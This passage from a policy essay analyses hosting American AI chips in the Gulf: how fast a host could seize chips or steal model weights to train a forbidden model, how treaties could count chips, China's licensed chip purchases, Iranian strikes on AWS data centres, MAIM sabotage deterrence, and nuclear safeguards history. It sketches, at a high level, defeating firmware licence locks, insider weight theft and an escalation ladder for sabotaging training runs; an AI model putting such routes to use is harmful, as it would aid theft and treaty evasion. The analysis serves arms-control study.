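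The more chips a host has, the shorter the licence period has to be. A 30-day licence would interrupt a 38-day run on 35,000 chips, but 500,000 chips would finish the same run in less than three days, before the licence expired. Licensing a fixed number of operations instead of days has the same problem, since each chip's share of a 10^26-operation run shrinks as the number of chips grows. At the largest sites, the supplier might have to renew licences every day, and any fault in the renewal system would then shut down honest customers.

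A host with physical possession of the chips and a good electronics laboratory might also try to defeat the licensing lock by altering the firmware or extracting its keys. It would need to do this for only one type of chip, and could practise on a few units before seizing the rest. Licensing would still help if this work took longer than detection and response, but only for chips whose owners had installed the necessary firmware.

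### Stealing a finished model

The host's fastest route to a dangerous model may be to copy the weights of an existing one. A data centre that serves users of an American model has to keep the model's weights on site, at least in encrypted form, and the chips need them in usable form to answer a question. If the host gets a readable copy, it doesn't have to train a model, and C in the breakout formula falls to zero.

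A limit on training runs would not cover this, because the American company has already done the training, perhaps legally. For this route, we assume that the treaty also allows only approved companies to possess models above a certain capability.

A host that stole the model would need very little hardware to run it. By SemiAnalysis' figures, each GB300 has 278 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight chips are barely enough to hold a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights, and one rack is more than enough. A 35,000-chip site has 486 racks, and the host could use the other 485 to run many more copies or train the model further. Training it for another 10^25 operations, enough to change its behaviour substantially, would take less than four days.

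An insider may be better placed than soldiers to steal the weights. If soldiers cut the power when they seize the site, the readable copy in the chips' memory disappears and only encrypted files remain. An insider who secretly copies the weights before a seizure avoids this problem. The tenant might not notice for months, if ever, because it still has its own copy and the service works as before.

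RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the best-known scale for protecting model weights in 2024, with five levels. A company at the lowest level should be able to stop amateurs, and one at the third should be able to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. A company at the highest level should be able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND thought that reaching that level would take years and require help from national security agencies.

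A hostile host is unusually hard to defend against, even at the highest security level. It controls the power supply and the police, may own the building, and can pressure local employees and their families. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that protection against insiders working for a government might require concentrating chips in a few places. If the UAE disperses its data centres to protect them from missiles, protecting them from insiders becomes harder, because each new site needs its own guards and trusted technicians.

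Little is publicly known about security at the hosted sites. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a visit to a G42 data centre, where representatives of G42 and Microsoft said that the controls matched typical American commercial standards. The visiting researchers found no evidence against this, but they questioned whether commercial standards in either the US or the UAE would be enough against state-backed attackers. Just Security adds that the July 2026 rule may make weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

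A tenant could keep its newest models out of hosted sites and serve users there with older ones. This is probably the most reliable protection available and requires no new technology, but it makes the site less useful to everyone who paid for it.

### Is there time to respond?

The total breakout time depends heavily on how well the host has prepared. The table shows the total for two invented cases, measured from the first breach. Each total is the sum of the time needed for access, setup and computing.

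The prepared host's own engineers already run the machines and have collected code and training data. They need two weeks to take control and start training, and they reach 35 percent of peak speed. The unprepared host takes over a site that foreigners ran. It needs four months to regain control and assemble a team, and it reaches 20 percent of peak speed. Because of experiments and mistakes, it uses three times the computation of the final run.

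| Chips | 10^26 limit, prepared | 10^26 limit, unprepared | 10^27 limit, prepared | 10^27 limit, unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 52 days | 10 months | 13 months | 5.8 years |
| 100,000 | 27 days | 6 months | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| 500,000 | 17 days | 4 months | 40 days | 9 months |

Hosting shortens the host's breakout time for 10^26 in every case, compared with the baseline of two years or more, and a prepared host's breakout time falls to weeks.

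In peacetime, foreign staff and tenants would notice an open seizure within about two days. Other governments would then have seven weeks to respond if the prepared host had 35,000 chips, but only about two weeks if it had 500,000. They could stop deliveries in that time, but the run would continue. Sanctions might persuade the host to give up, though governments rarely agree on serious sanctions in two weeks.

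An attack on the data centre could work faster. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres have shown that Gulf sites are vulnerable, and a supplier with a capable air force could presumably do at least as much damage. But it would be bombing a partner's territory, possibly with American employees nearby, to stop a training run whose result might be disappointing. The host could reasonably doubt that any president would give the order.

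Under a wider agreement to pause AI development, the other parties could respond by resuming their own work. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile once a country has less than 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance, because the burden of monitoring strict enough to deter cheating then outweighs what the parties gain from cooperating. The example concerns two leading AI powers and assumes what each would gain, so the exact figure doesn't apply to a host. Still, at the 10^26 limit, only an unprepared host with 35,000 chips would take longer than 6.9 months to break out.

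Secret use of the chips is worse for everyone else than seizure, because they might learn of a forbidden run only when they see what the model can do. If a government uses its own company's chips and inspections are only occasional, detection could take two to ten months. A prepared host with 35,000 chips finishes the smaller run in 52 days. Using every chip would upset customers, but a host with 100,000 chips could divert a fifth of them to the forbidden run and finish in about 80 days, including setup.

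A computing estimate matters little if the host starts with stolen weights. If it copied them in advance, it could be running the model within days, and the theft might never be discovered.

With 35,000 chips under the looser limit, even a prepared host would need about 13 months, long enough for several inspections. Epoch AI has estimated that developers gain little from runs longer than about nine months, because they could do better by starting later with improved chips and algorithms. A host cut off from new chips has less reason to wait, but it would still have to keep a large training run secret for a year.

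### Would the host want to?

Most governments that could seize the chips probably won't, because they would lose too much. A Gulf state that breaks the hosting terms would give up future American chips and would probably lose its foreign tenants. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also depend on American military support, which matters much more to them during a war with Iran.

The chips would also become outdated quickly. Computing capacity at the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips would shrink by about 70 percent in a year relative to the largest data centre. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as its Blackwell chips, so a host cut off from new chips today would soon be using several times as much electricity as its competitors for the same work.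 Seizing the chips therefore makes little sense for a country that wants to become a permanent AI power.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* observes that computing power, unlike oil, has no single point that one party can capture, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centres. The Gulf states control much of the energy and the buildings, while American companies control the chips and most of the software, so each side has something to withhold.

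The host would face most of these consequences only after finishing the forbidden model. They therefore deter a government that cares about its position in five years much more than one that thinks it needs a particular capability within months, perhaps for a cyberattack or a weapon, and would accept the chips falling into disrepair afterwards.

The financial argument is also weaker than before the war, because a host that earns less from its foreign tenants has less to lose by driving them away. Just Security calculates that a six-month construction delay, moderately higher building costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent would probably push returns on a UAE data centre below those in the United States.

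The supplier's own dependence on the host also restrains it. American companies have tenants and equipment at these sites, and Washington wants Gulf investment and military cooperation. If the evidence of a breach were ambiguous, as it often would be for secret training, some officials would argue for more talks. The host could expect this and conclude that a secret violation would have much milder consequences than the terms imply.

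The threat of stopping deliveries also fails to deter the host if the United States has already stopped them for another reason, such as a quarrel over oil or China. The host then loses the next generation of chips whether or not it honours its promises about the 35,000 working chips it still has. To deter it from breaking those promises, the United States would have to offer a believable way to get deliveries back.

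## Estimating the breakout time of the supplier and its rivals

Sending chips abroad could help or hinder the United States if it decided to break a limit on AI. American companies can still use the chips over a network, but only while the host can supply electricity, remains willing to cooperate, and can protect the chips from air attack.

The estimates below assume a treaty that caps every state at 1 million H100-equivalents and bans any model that takes 10^28 operations or more to develop. That threshold is about twice what the largest training runs of late 2026 would use if the recent trend continues. The estimates also assume that the United States has its full million at home and can use another million in other countries.

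### Three ways to count the same chips

A cap needs a rule for deciding which chips count toward each state's total. Negotiators could count the chips on a state's territory, the chips its government and companies own, or the chips they can use.

If only territory counts, the United States is within its cap and has 2 million H100-equivalents to work with. At 40 percent of peak speed, the million at home would need

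10^28 / (1,000,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or 292 days

Adding the million foreign chips halves the computing time to 146 days. Total breakout time falls by slightly less than half because it also includes access and setup. If those take a month, the total falls from 322 days to 176.

This assumes the two groups of chips can share the work. Chips on different continents exchange data too slowly for an ordinary training run, so splitting one between them would lower u. But the 10^28 operations cover a model's whole development, including experiments and the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. The United States could do much of this other work abroad and keep the final training run at home.

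If the treaty counts chips by owner and American companies own the foreign chips, the United States would be a million chips over its cap. The companies could sell those chips to a company in the host country and rent them back the same day, which would satisfy the treaty and leave breakout time at 146 days. Counting chips by user would close this gap, because the rented chips would still count as American. The United States would have to give up a million chips, and its computing time would return to 292 days.

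The rules also give different answers for existing arrangements.

| Chips | By territory | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | UAE | Probably UAE | United States, if OpenAI is the tenant |
| Amazon's data centres in Bahrain | Bahrain | United States | Amazon's customers, from many countries |
| Malaysian servers rented to a Chinese company | Malaysia | Malaysia | China |

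Territory is the easiest to verify, since inspectors can count the chips in a building. Verifying ownership requires company registers and invoices. Use is the hardest to verify, because a cloud provider can reassign a chip from one customer to another in seconds. A treaty would have to decide whether "use" means what a company is running today or what it could run if it displaced its other customers. The second meaning matters more for breakout time, because Amazon could cancel its Bahraini customers' jobs and give all the chips to an American laboratory.

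Some chips would have to count toward two countries' totals. The United States can use a chip in Abu Dhabi over the network, and the Emirati government can seize it, so the chip shortens both countries' breakout times. The national totals would then add up to more chips than exist, which is correct when estimating each country's breakout time separately, though awkward for negotiators.

US export law already includes versions of all three rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales to China, makes license review depend on where the buyer is, where its parent company has its headquarters, and who will use the chips remotely. One odd result of combining these tests is that BIS reviews a Chinese company's order for its data centers in China case by case, but presumes that it will refuse an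 order from the same company's subsidiary in Singapore.

### Can the host refuse?

If the host cuts off the foreign chips on the day the United States breaks the treaty, the gain disappears and computing takes 292 days again. A later refusal is worth less, because the United States keeps the work already done, provided it has saved copies at home. If the host acts on day d, and the job isn't finished by then, the total computing time is

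292 − d days

A host that waits 60 days leaves the United States with a 232-day job. Every day of hesitation saves the United States a day.

A host government can stop an American tenant from using the chips much more easily than it can seize and use them itself. Running the chips would take passwords, engineers and a working network, but to stop the tenant, the government only needs to cut the power or the fibre-optic cables. All the current hosts could probably do this. Companies close to the government run the buildings in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. Amazon runs its own buildings in Bahrain, but the government could still disconnect them from the grid and stop fuel deliveries to the backup generators.

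A host might not be willing to stop an American training run. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on the United States for future chips and military protection, and no treaty obliges them to intervene. They also might not know about the run, since a host can see how much power a data center uses but not what model is being trained there. China would therefore be unwise to treat today's Gulf hosts as a check on the United States. It would have more reason to trust a host that had less to lose by defying Washington, but such a host would also have less to lose by seizing the chips.

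### Does Gulf electricity add to American computing?

Supporters of hosting argue that it gives American companies computing power they couldn't otherwise have. A new data centre in the United States can take years to get a grid connection, while the Gulf states have energy and land available. Critics object that chips are scarce too, so each one installed in Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for sites in Texas or Virginia.

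Both can be true, depending on whether chips or power runs out first. Suppose American companies can buy 100,000 chips but have power at home for only 80,000. Sending 20,000 to the Gulf lets them run chips that would otherwise sit idle. Sending 50,000 still adds only 20,000 running chips. The other 30,000 could have run at home, but are now where a host could refuse access to them.

So far, the Gulf has had little spare power ready to use. Connecting a large data centre in the UAE took nearly two years even before the war, and Humain's construction in Saudi Arabia has lagged behind what its chip licence allows. Meanwhile, American companies are still finding sites at home. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, including about $18 billion for data centres in Louisiana.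 Power may also be delayed at some of those sites, but hosting chips abroad has clearly not been the main source of new American computing.

A Gulf site also adds to American computing capacity only if an American tenant uses it. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chips that G42 rents to Emirati customers, or that the Emirati armed forces buy, don't add to that capacity unless their owners later let Americans use them.

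The objection about scarce chips has influenced policy on China. Under the January rule, an exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order, and that factories won't divert capacity from chips for American users. Approved recipients in the UAE don't need a licence, so exporters who supply them don't certify either point.

The argument would change if a cap counted only the computing power within a country's territory. An American company that had reached the limit at home could then add computing power only by going abroad, even if it had plenty of electricity in Texas. Hosting would add to American computing power by evading the cap.

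### What China can buy directly

The conditions on hosted chips are partly meant to keep the chips from China. The protection these conditions provide depends on what chips China can get by other means, which for most of 2026 included buying from Nvidia and AMD with a US licence.

Before January, BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales. The new rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The GB300, the chip licensed for G42 and Humain, does not qualify because its TPP is at least 40,000.

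Under the rule, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000. The limit rises with American purchases and applies to each product separately, so it puts no fixed ceiling on China's stock.

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that, since Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, chips for China have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. The laboratory checks nothing after delivery, when BIS relies mainly on the buyer's description of its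 physical security, its procedures for screening remote users, and a list of those users if they are in China or seven other countries or have a parent company there. Buyers that rent out the chips must also agree to get permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on them.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on the licences. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) puts the approved total at 879,868 chips, out of more than 3.4 million that exporters asked to ship between December 2025 and May 2026. If all the approvals fell under the January rule, exporters could not ship all the approved chips unless American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same kinds.

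The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Commerce replied that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

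McGuire also described the chips as shipped, but most apparently never reached their buyers. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports.

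These accounts are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Kessler was right, nearly all the stored chips must have reached Hong Kong after mid-July. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the reported number of stored chips may be too high.

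Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent. AMD has said only that it complies with export law.

### What guarding hosted chips is still worth

The table compares these quantities with the chips the United States has licensed for the Gulf. It treats every chip approved for China as an H200. The low end of each Gulf range uses the GB300's value in training, and the high end uses the conversion for quotas.

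| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Requested for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved for China in the same period | 880,000 |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Smuggled, in cases collected by Epoch AI | 282,000 |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Licensed for G42 in November 2025 | 88,000 to 126,000 |
| Licensed for Humain in November 2025 | 88,000 to 126,000 |

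Six months of approvals covered about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in a year, and seven to ten times as much as Commerce licensed for G42.

Guarding a host's chips delays China less when China has more chips from other sources. If China broke the same hypothetical ban using only one year of Huawei's output, it would need 332 days of computing at 40 percent of peak speed, which is generous given Huawei's software problems. Diverting all 35,000 of G42's licensed chips would cut this to 302 days, so guarding them would delay China by 30 days. If China also had the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for sale, it would need 166 days without G42's chips and 158 with them, so guarding G42's chips would delay it by only 8 days.

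Both figures are too high because China has more chips than this, from earlier purchases and smuggling. But they show how a supplier can undo the benefit of strict terms in Abu Dhabi by selling on looser ones in Shenzhen. One licence for Tencent can give China more than it would gain from the 35,000 chips an inspector might spend a year keeping out of its hands.

There are still good reasons to guard the Gulf sites. Few of the approved chips have been delivered, so for now the benefit is closer to 30 days than to 8. The GB300s also do more work per unit of electricity than anything China can legally buy. Hosted sites may hold the weights of American models, and stealing them could save a rival far more time than a shipment of chips would. A licence for Alibaba doesn't help a Chinese weapons laboratory that BIS would refuse to license, unless Alibaba lets it use the chips.

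The chips in Hong Kong are idle, but they still matter to China's breakout time. They are already on Chinese territory, and the reported obstacle to using them is Beijing's own import policy, which the government could change in a day. China would still need somewhere to run them, since 600,000 H200s draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Once running, they could do the 10^28 operations in about 16 months. These chips would already count against China under a territorial cap, but under a cap based on use they might not count until they were switched on.

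### The attacks on Gulf data centres

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE directly, and another came down near an Amazon site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

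The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged equipment. Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones that are meant to fail independently. Two of them went offline together, and so did storage, databases and other basic services.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July they claimed a cruise-missile strike on what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain.

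On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore the data and services that existed only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers of the UAE sites had already moved their work to other regions. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

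The war is also leading the UAE to revise its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to six sources cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan notes that Iran had named the campus as a target.

A missile strike on the foreign site would lengthen the supplier's breakout time much as a host's refusal would. If an enemy destroys the million chips abroad on day 30, the United States needs 262 days of computing instead of 146. The damage in the Gulf lasted more than 146 days, so the United States couldn't count on getting the chips back in time. It would also lose anything stored only at the foreign site, as some of Amazon's customers did.

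A cautious planner would therefore count a million chips in the Gulf as fewer than a million. The discount should be largest for a breakout attempt, which is likely to come during a crisis, when attacks are also more likely. Iran shut down two zones using only drones, so even a regional power with no advanced AI of its own could reduce the computing power available to the United States.

### Exposure as a source of stability

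In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat this vulnerability as useful, though most people would count it as a drawback of hosting. They argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability threatens its rivals' survival whether it controls the system or loses control of it, so the rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to attempt such a project. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

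The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil its training runs, and open cyberattacks could disable its cooling or power. Missile strikes on data centres would be among the most extreme steps and, according to the paper, would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM shortens the time others need to respond to a breakout, because a cyberattack or missile could stop a training run within days of its discovery. They would then be safe even if breakout took only a few months, provided they found out in time.

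This works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that sites above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying a site would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, complicate cooling, and make it very hard to add chips later. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They nevertheless want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also propose building large sites far from cities and allowing inspections, so that states don't attack data centres that only run services such as chatbots.

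By this reasoning, hosting could make an American breakout less tempting. A rival's threat to bomb chips in Abu Dhabi, though a grave step, is more credible than a threat to bomb chips in Texas, which would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The effect is limited, because even if a rival destroyed all the foreign chips, the United States could still break out in 292 days with its chips at home.

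The war with Iran gives this theory mixed support. It confirmed that data centres are easy to damage, but Iran wasn't trying to stop a dangerous training run. In July, its forces announced the strike in Bahrain together with attacks on US military sites in Jordan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. Deterrence works only if states that stay within the limit are left alone, but training smaller models would not have protected Amazon's buildings.

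*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for mutual deterrence over a race but identifies two weaknesses in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving a rival with no obvious target. And if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation.

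Secret projects are a problem even with today's large data centres, because nobody can threaten a training run they don't know about. By the earlier estimate, it might take two to ten months to catch a host training a forbidden model on its own chips, and a great power would presumably hide its work at least as well. Rivals who feared acting too late might strike on weak evidence. If the site were in the Gulf, the host would suffer the damage and casualties for a decision made in Washington.

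The UAE is reportedly responding to the war by favouring smaller hardened sites over a single campus. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo this kind of fortification, but Emirati officials have a clear reason for it, since Iran has already bombed data centres in their country. Chinese analysts who saw a tunnel entrance in a satellite image would have to judge whether it was built to protect banking records from drones or to protect an AI training run from a Chinese attack.

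## How conditions on nuclear supply became international safeguards

The United States sets the terms for hosted chips on its own, without a treaty. Nuclear supply started the same way. In the 1950s, American officials inspected reactors abroad because the United States had supplied them. About fifteen years later, an international agency carried out the inspections under a treaty that covered whole countries. If a supplier's terms can grow into a treaty system, nuclear supply is the best example of how that happens.

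### American inspectors first

In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would not share peaceful nuclear technology without effective safeguards, meaning inspections and records that show nobody has diverted material to weapons. David Fischer, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) why this was strange at the time. Governments could usually see for themselves whether the other side had kept a treaty, for example whether it had handed over a promised territory, but safeguards would require a country to let foreigners into its most advanced laboratories.

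A 1954 US law allowed the government to share nuclear technology with other countries, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 of them, according to the IAEA. The agreements required safeguards, which American inspectors applied at first. Customers accepted the inspections because they wanted the technology and had few other suppliers. They also found inspectors from a friendly country easier to accept than international inspectors, who might come from an enemy state.

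The IAEA opened in 1957 but had little to do. There was a glut of nuclear material, so hardly anyone needed the stockpile the Agency was supposed to distribute. Fischer writes that for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The United States inspected some nuclear supplies, and from 1958 the European community Euratom inspected others. The rest moved without inspection.

### Handing the inspections to the Agency

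The Agency's first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only research reactors that produced up to 100 megawatts of heat. The host had to approve each inspector, got at least a week's notice of a routine visit and chose the inspector's route through the country. The Soviet Union and India had opposed even these limited rules.

American officials still wanted the Agency to take over. They had spent years trying to agree on a common standard with other Western suppliers, because a supplier with looser conditions can win customers from stricter ones. Between 1961 and 1963, the Kennedy administration debated whether to force its customers to accept the Agency's inspectors and decided persuasion was generally better.

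In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position and strongly supported IAEA safeguards, probably because it had begun to worry more about a West German bomb than about inspectors. New rules from 1965 onward covered reactors of every size, and later the plants that make fuel or extract plutonium from it.

To transfer safeguards to the Agency, the United States, the customer and the Agency signed an agreement and drew up an inventory of the supplied items. Once the Agency accepted the inventory, its inspectors took over, and the United States suspended its own inspection rights without giving them up. For Israel this happened on 15 June 1966, according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1966). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme in Congress, heard in the mid-1960s that six countries had amended their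 agreements in the previous year to allow such a transfer.

### From supplied items to whole countries

The IAEA now did the inspecting, but in most cases its inspections still covered only the supplied items. A country could open its American reactor to the IAEA and run another one without inspection. India did roughly this. *IAEA and International Safeguards* notes that the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from facilities outside IAEA safeguards, while the agency was inspecting others in the country. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use, before inspection became a normal condition of sale.

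American export terms could not close this gap alone, because they covered only what America sold. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed it for the countries that joined. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. They also agreed to accept IAEA safeguards, in a clause reprinted in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. These safeguards cover all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it.

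The Agency had the power to do this because its founding statute allowed a country to invite inspections of its own plants. The United States got the Thai delegation to propose this at the 1956 conference on the statute. Most diplomats found the idea naive, and Fischer, who was there, remembers wondering what nation in its right mind would invite inspectors in.

The industrial countries that now faced inspections everywhere made sure these would be lighter. The model agreement of 1971 limited routine inspections to agreed points inside a plant, made them less frequent and set a fixed list of tasks. The United States also offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection. DTRA's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* traces that offer to the NPT negotiations, where other countries feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The offer excluded sites important to national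 security and let Washington withdraw a plant from the list of those offered.

The new system was also bad at finding hidden plants. Fischer coined the word "mufomania", from "material unaccounted for", to describe the Agency's fixation on exact accounting at declared sites. While experts argued over whether anyone could track every gram of plutonium through a large German or Japanese plant, Iraq and North Korea were running secret nuclear programs. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work, and more than 140 countries now have one. Chip inspectors could easily make the same mistake by accounting for every chip at a declared site in Abu Dhabi while missing an undeclared building.

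### The UAE renounces enrichment

The United States still attaches its own terms to nuclear exports, in addition to those of the treaty. The strictest are in its 2009 agreement with the UAE, which entered into force on 17 December that year, according to Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. Article 7 bars the UAE from having any plant on its territory that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. No U.S. partner had previously accepted such a ban in a nuclear cooperation agreement.

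The old bilateral rights remain as a backup in the U.S.-UAE agreement, reproduced in full in U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). If the UAE breaks Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand its equipment and material back, at fair market value. It must first consider whether the breach was deliberate and give the UAE a chance to correct an honest mistake. If the IAEA ever stopped inspecting, the two governments would have to set up an equivalent system, and American inspectors could do the inspections instead.

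The same two governments have agreed much looser terms for chips.

| Term | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | Chip rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Only as much fuel as the reactors and other agreed uses need | No limit |
| Military use | Forbidden, though a base may draw power from the grid | The armed forces can import chips without a licence |
| What inspections cover | All nuclear activities in the country | No inspections required by the rule itself |
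| Return of items | The United States can demand it after a serious breach | No duty to return chips |
| When the arrangement ends | Main conditions last as long as the items are in the country and usable | Unclear whether earlier licence conditions still apply |

Part of the difference is that an ordinary military use of chips, such as planning supply routes, is far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon. But the rows on return and expiry have little to do with how dangerous the goods are. BIS could add both terms to a chip licence now, though a right of return would still depend on the host allowing the chips to be collected.

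Critics in 2009 pointed out that the restriction did not bind other suppliers, such as France, Arms Control Today reported. Article 7 applies whoever sells the UAE its reactors, but France could still sell to a neighbour without asking for the same promise. The United States itself later agreed to ask for less in its new agreement with Saudi Arabia, which went to Congress in 2026 and doesn't require the kingdom to renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. According to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, only two of 26 current US agreements, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the stricter standard.

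The Saudi agreement relies on a bilateral safeguards arrangement with provisions "similar to aspects of" the protocol. The arrangement covers only part of the Saudi programme, and its details are still to come. The IAEA would still have a role, but a special deal between supplier and customer replaces a standard that most of the world has accepted. This partly reverses the transfers of the 1960s.

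The UAE may now ask for easier terms too, because the United States promised to treat it no worse than any of its neighbours. That promise helped secure a strict agreement in 2009, but now a concession to a neighbour can also loosen the UAE's agreement. Saudi Arabia has no known promise of this kind for chips.

### Russia's fuel at Bushehr

Iran, the host, owns the Bushehr reactor on its Gulf coast, while Russia, the supplier, is supposed to take back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Russia agreed in 1995 to help Iran build the reactor and to fuel it. After the United States objected, Russia promised Washington that it would also take back the spent fuel (Kucia, *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*).

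Iran at first rejected the clause. Under the deal it accepted in 2005, Russia would supply about 100 tonnes of fuel, and Iran would send it back after around ten years at its own expense, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The delay is partly because spent fuel is too hot and radioactive to move at once. Russian officials gave different figures for how long it had to cool in Iran, from two to five years.

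Most of Bushehr's spent fuel is probably still at the plant. In April 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, said that the plant held 72 tonnes of fuel and 210 tonnes of spent fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). A reactor of this type discharges about 20 tonnes a year, so 210 tonnes is roughly ten years' worth, and Bushehr joined the grid only in 2011. The spent fuel is not an emergency, because Iran would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. But the case shows that a duty to return material can go unfulfilled for years without anyone openly breaking it.

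During the war of 2026, projectiles hit the plant's grounds at least three times in March. Rosatom, the supplier, evacuated more than 400 people and then prepared to fly out about 200 more, leaving up to 50 volunteers. If a hosted data centre relies mainly on foreign engineers as its safeguard, a war can remove that safeguard within weeks.

Inspections have nevertheless continued at Bushehr more than anywhere else in Iran. IAEA inspectors visited the plant in September 2026, and it is the only Iranian site they have inspected since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has an obvious reason to let them in, because it needs more Russian fuel to keep the reactor running. But the plant is also much less sensitive than the enrichment sites, and nobody bombed it in 2025, so the fuel supply may not be the only reason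 inspections have continued there.

### Iran's uranium goes to Russia

The closest thing to treaty-based relocation happened on 28 December 2015, when a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material, in exchange for natural uranium. Under the nuclear deal Iran had agreed to that July, it could keep only 300 kg of enriched material, at no more than 3.67 percent enrichment.

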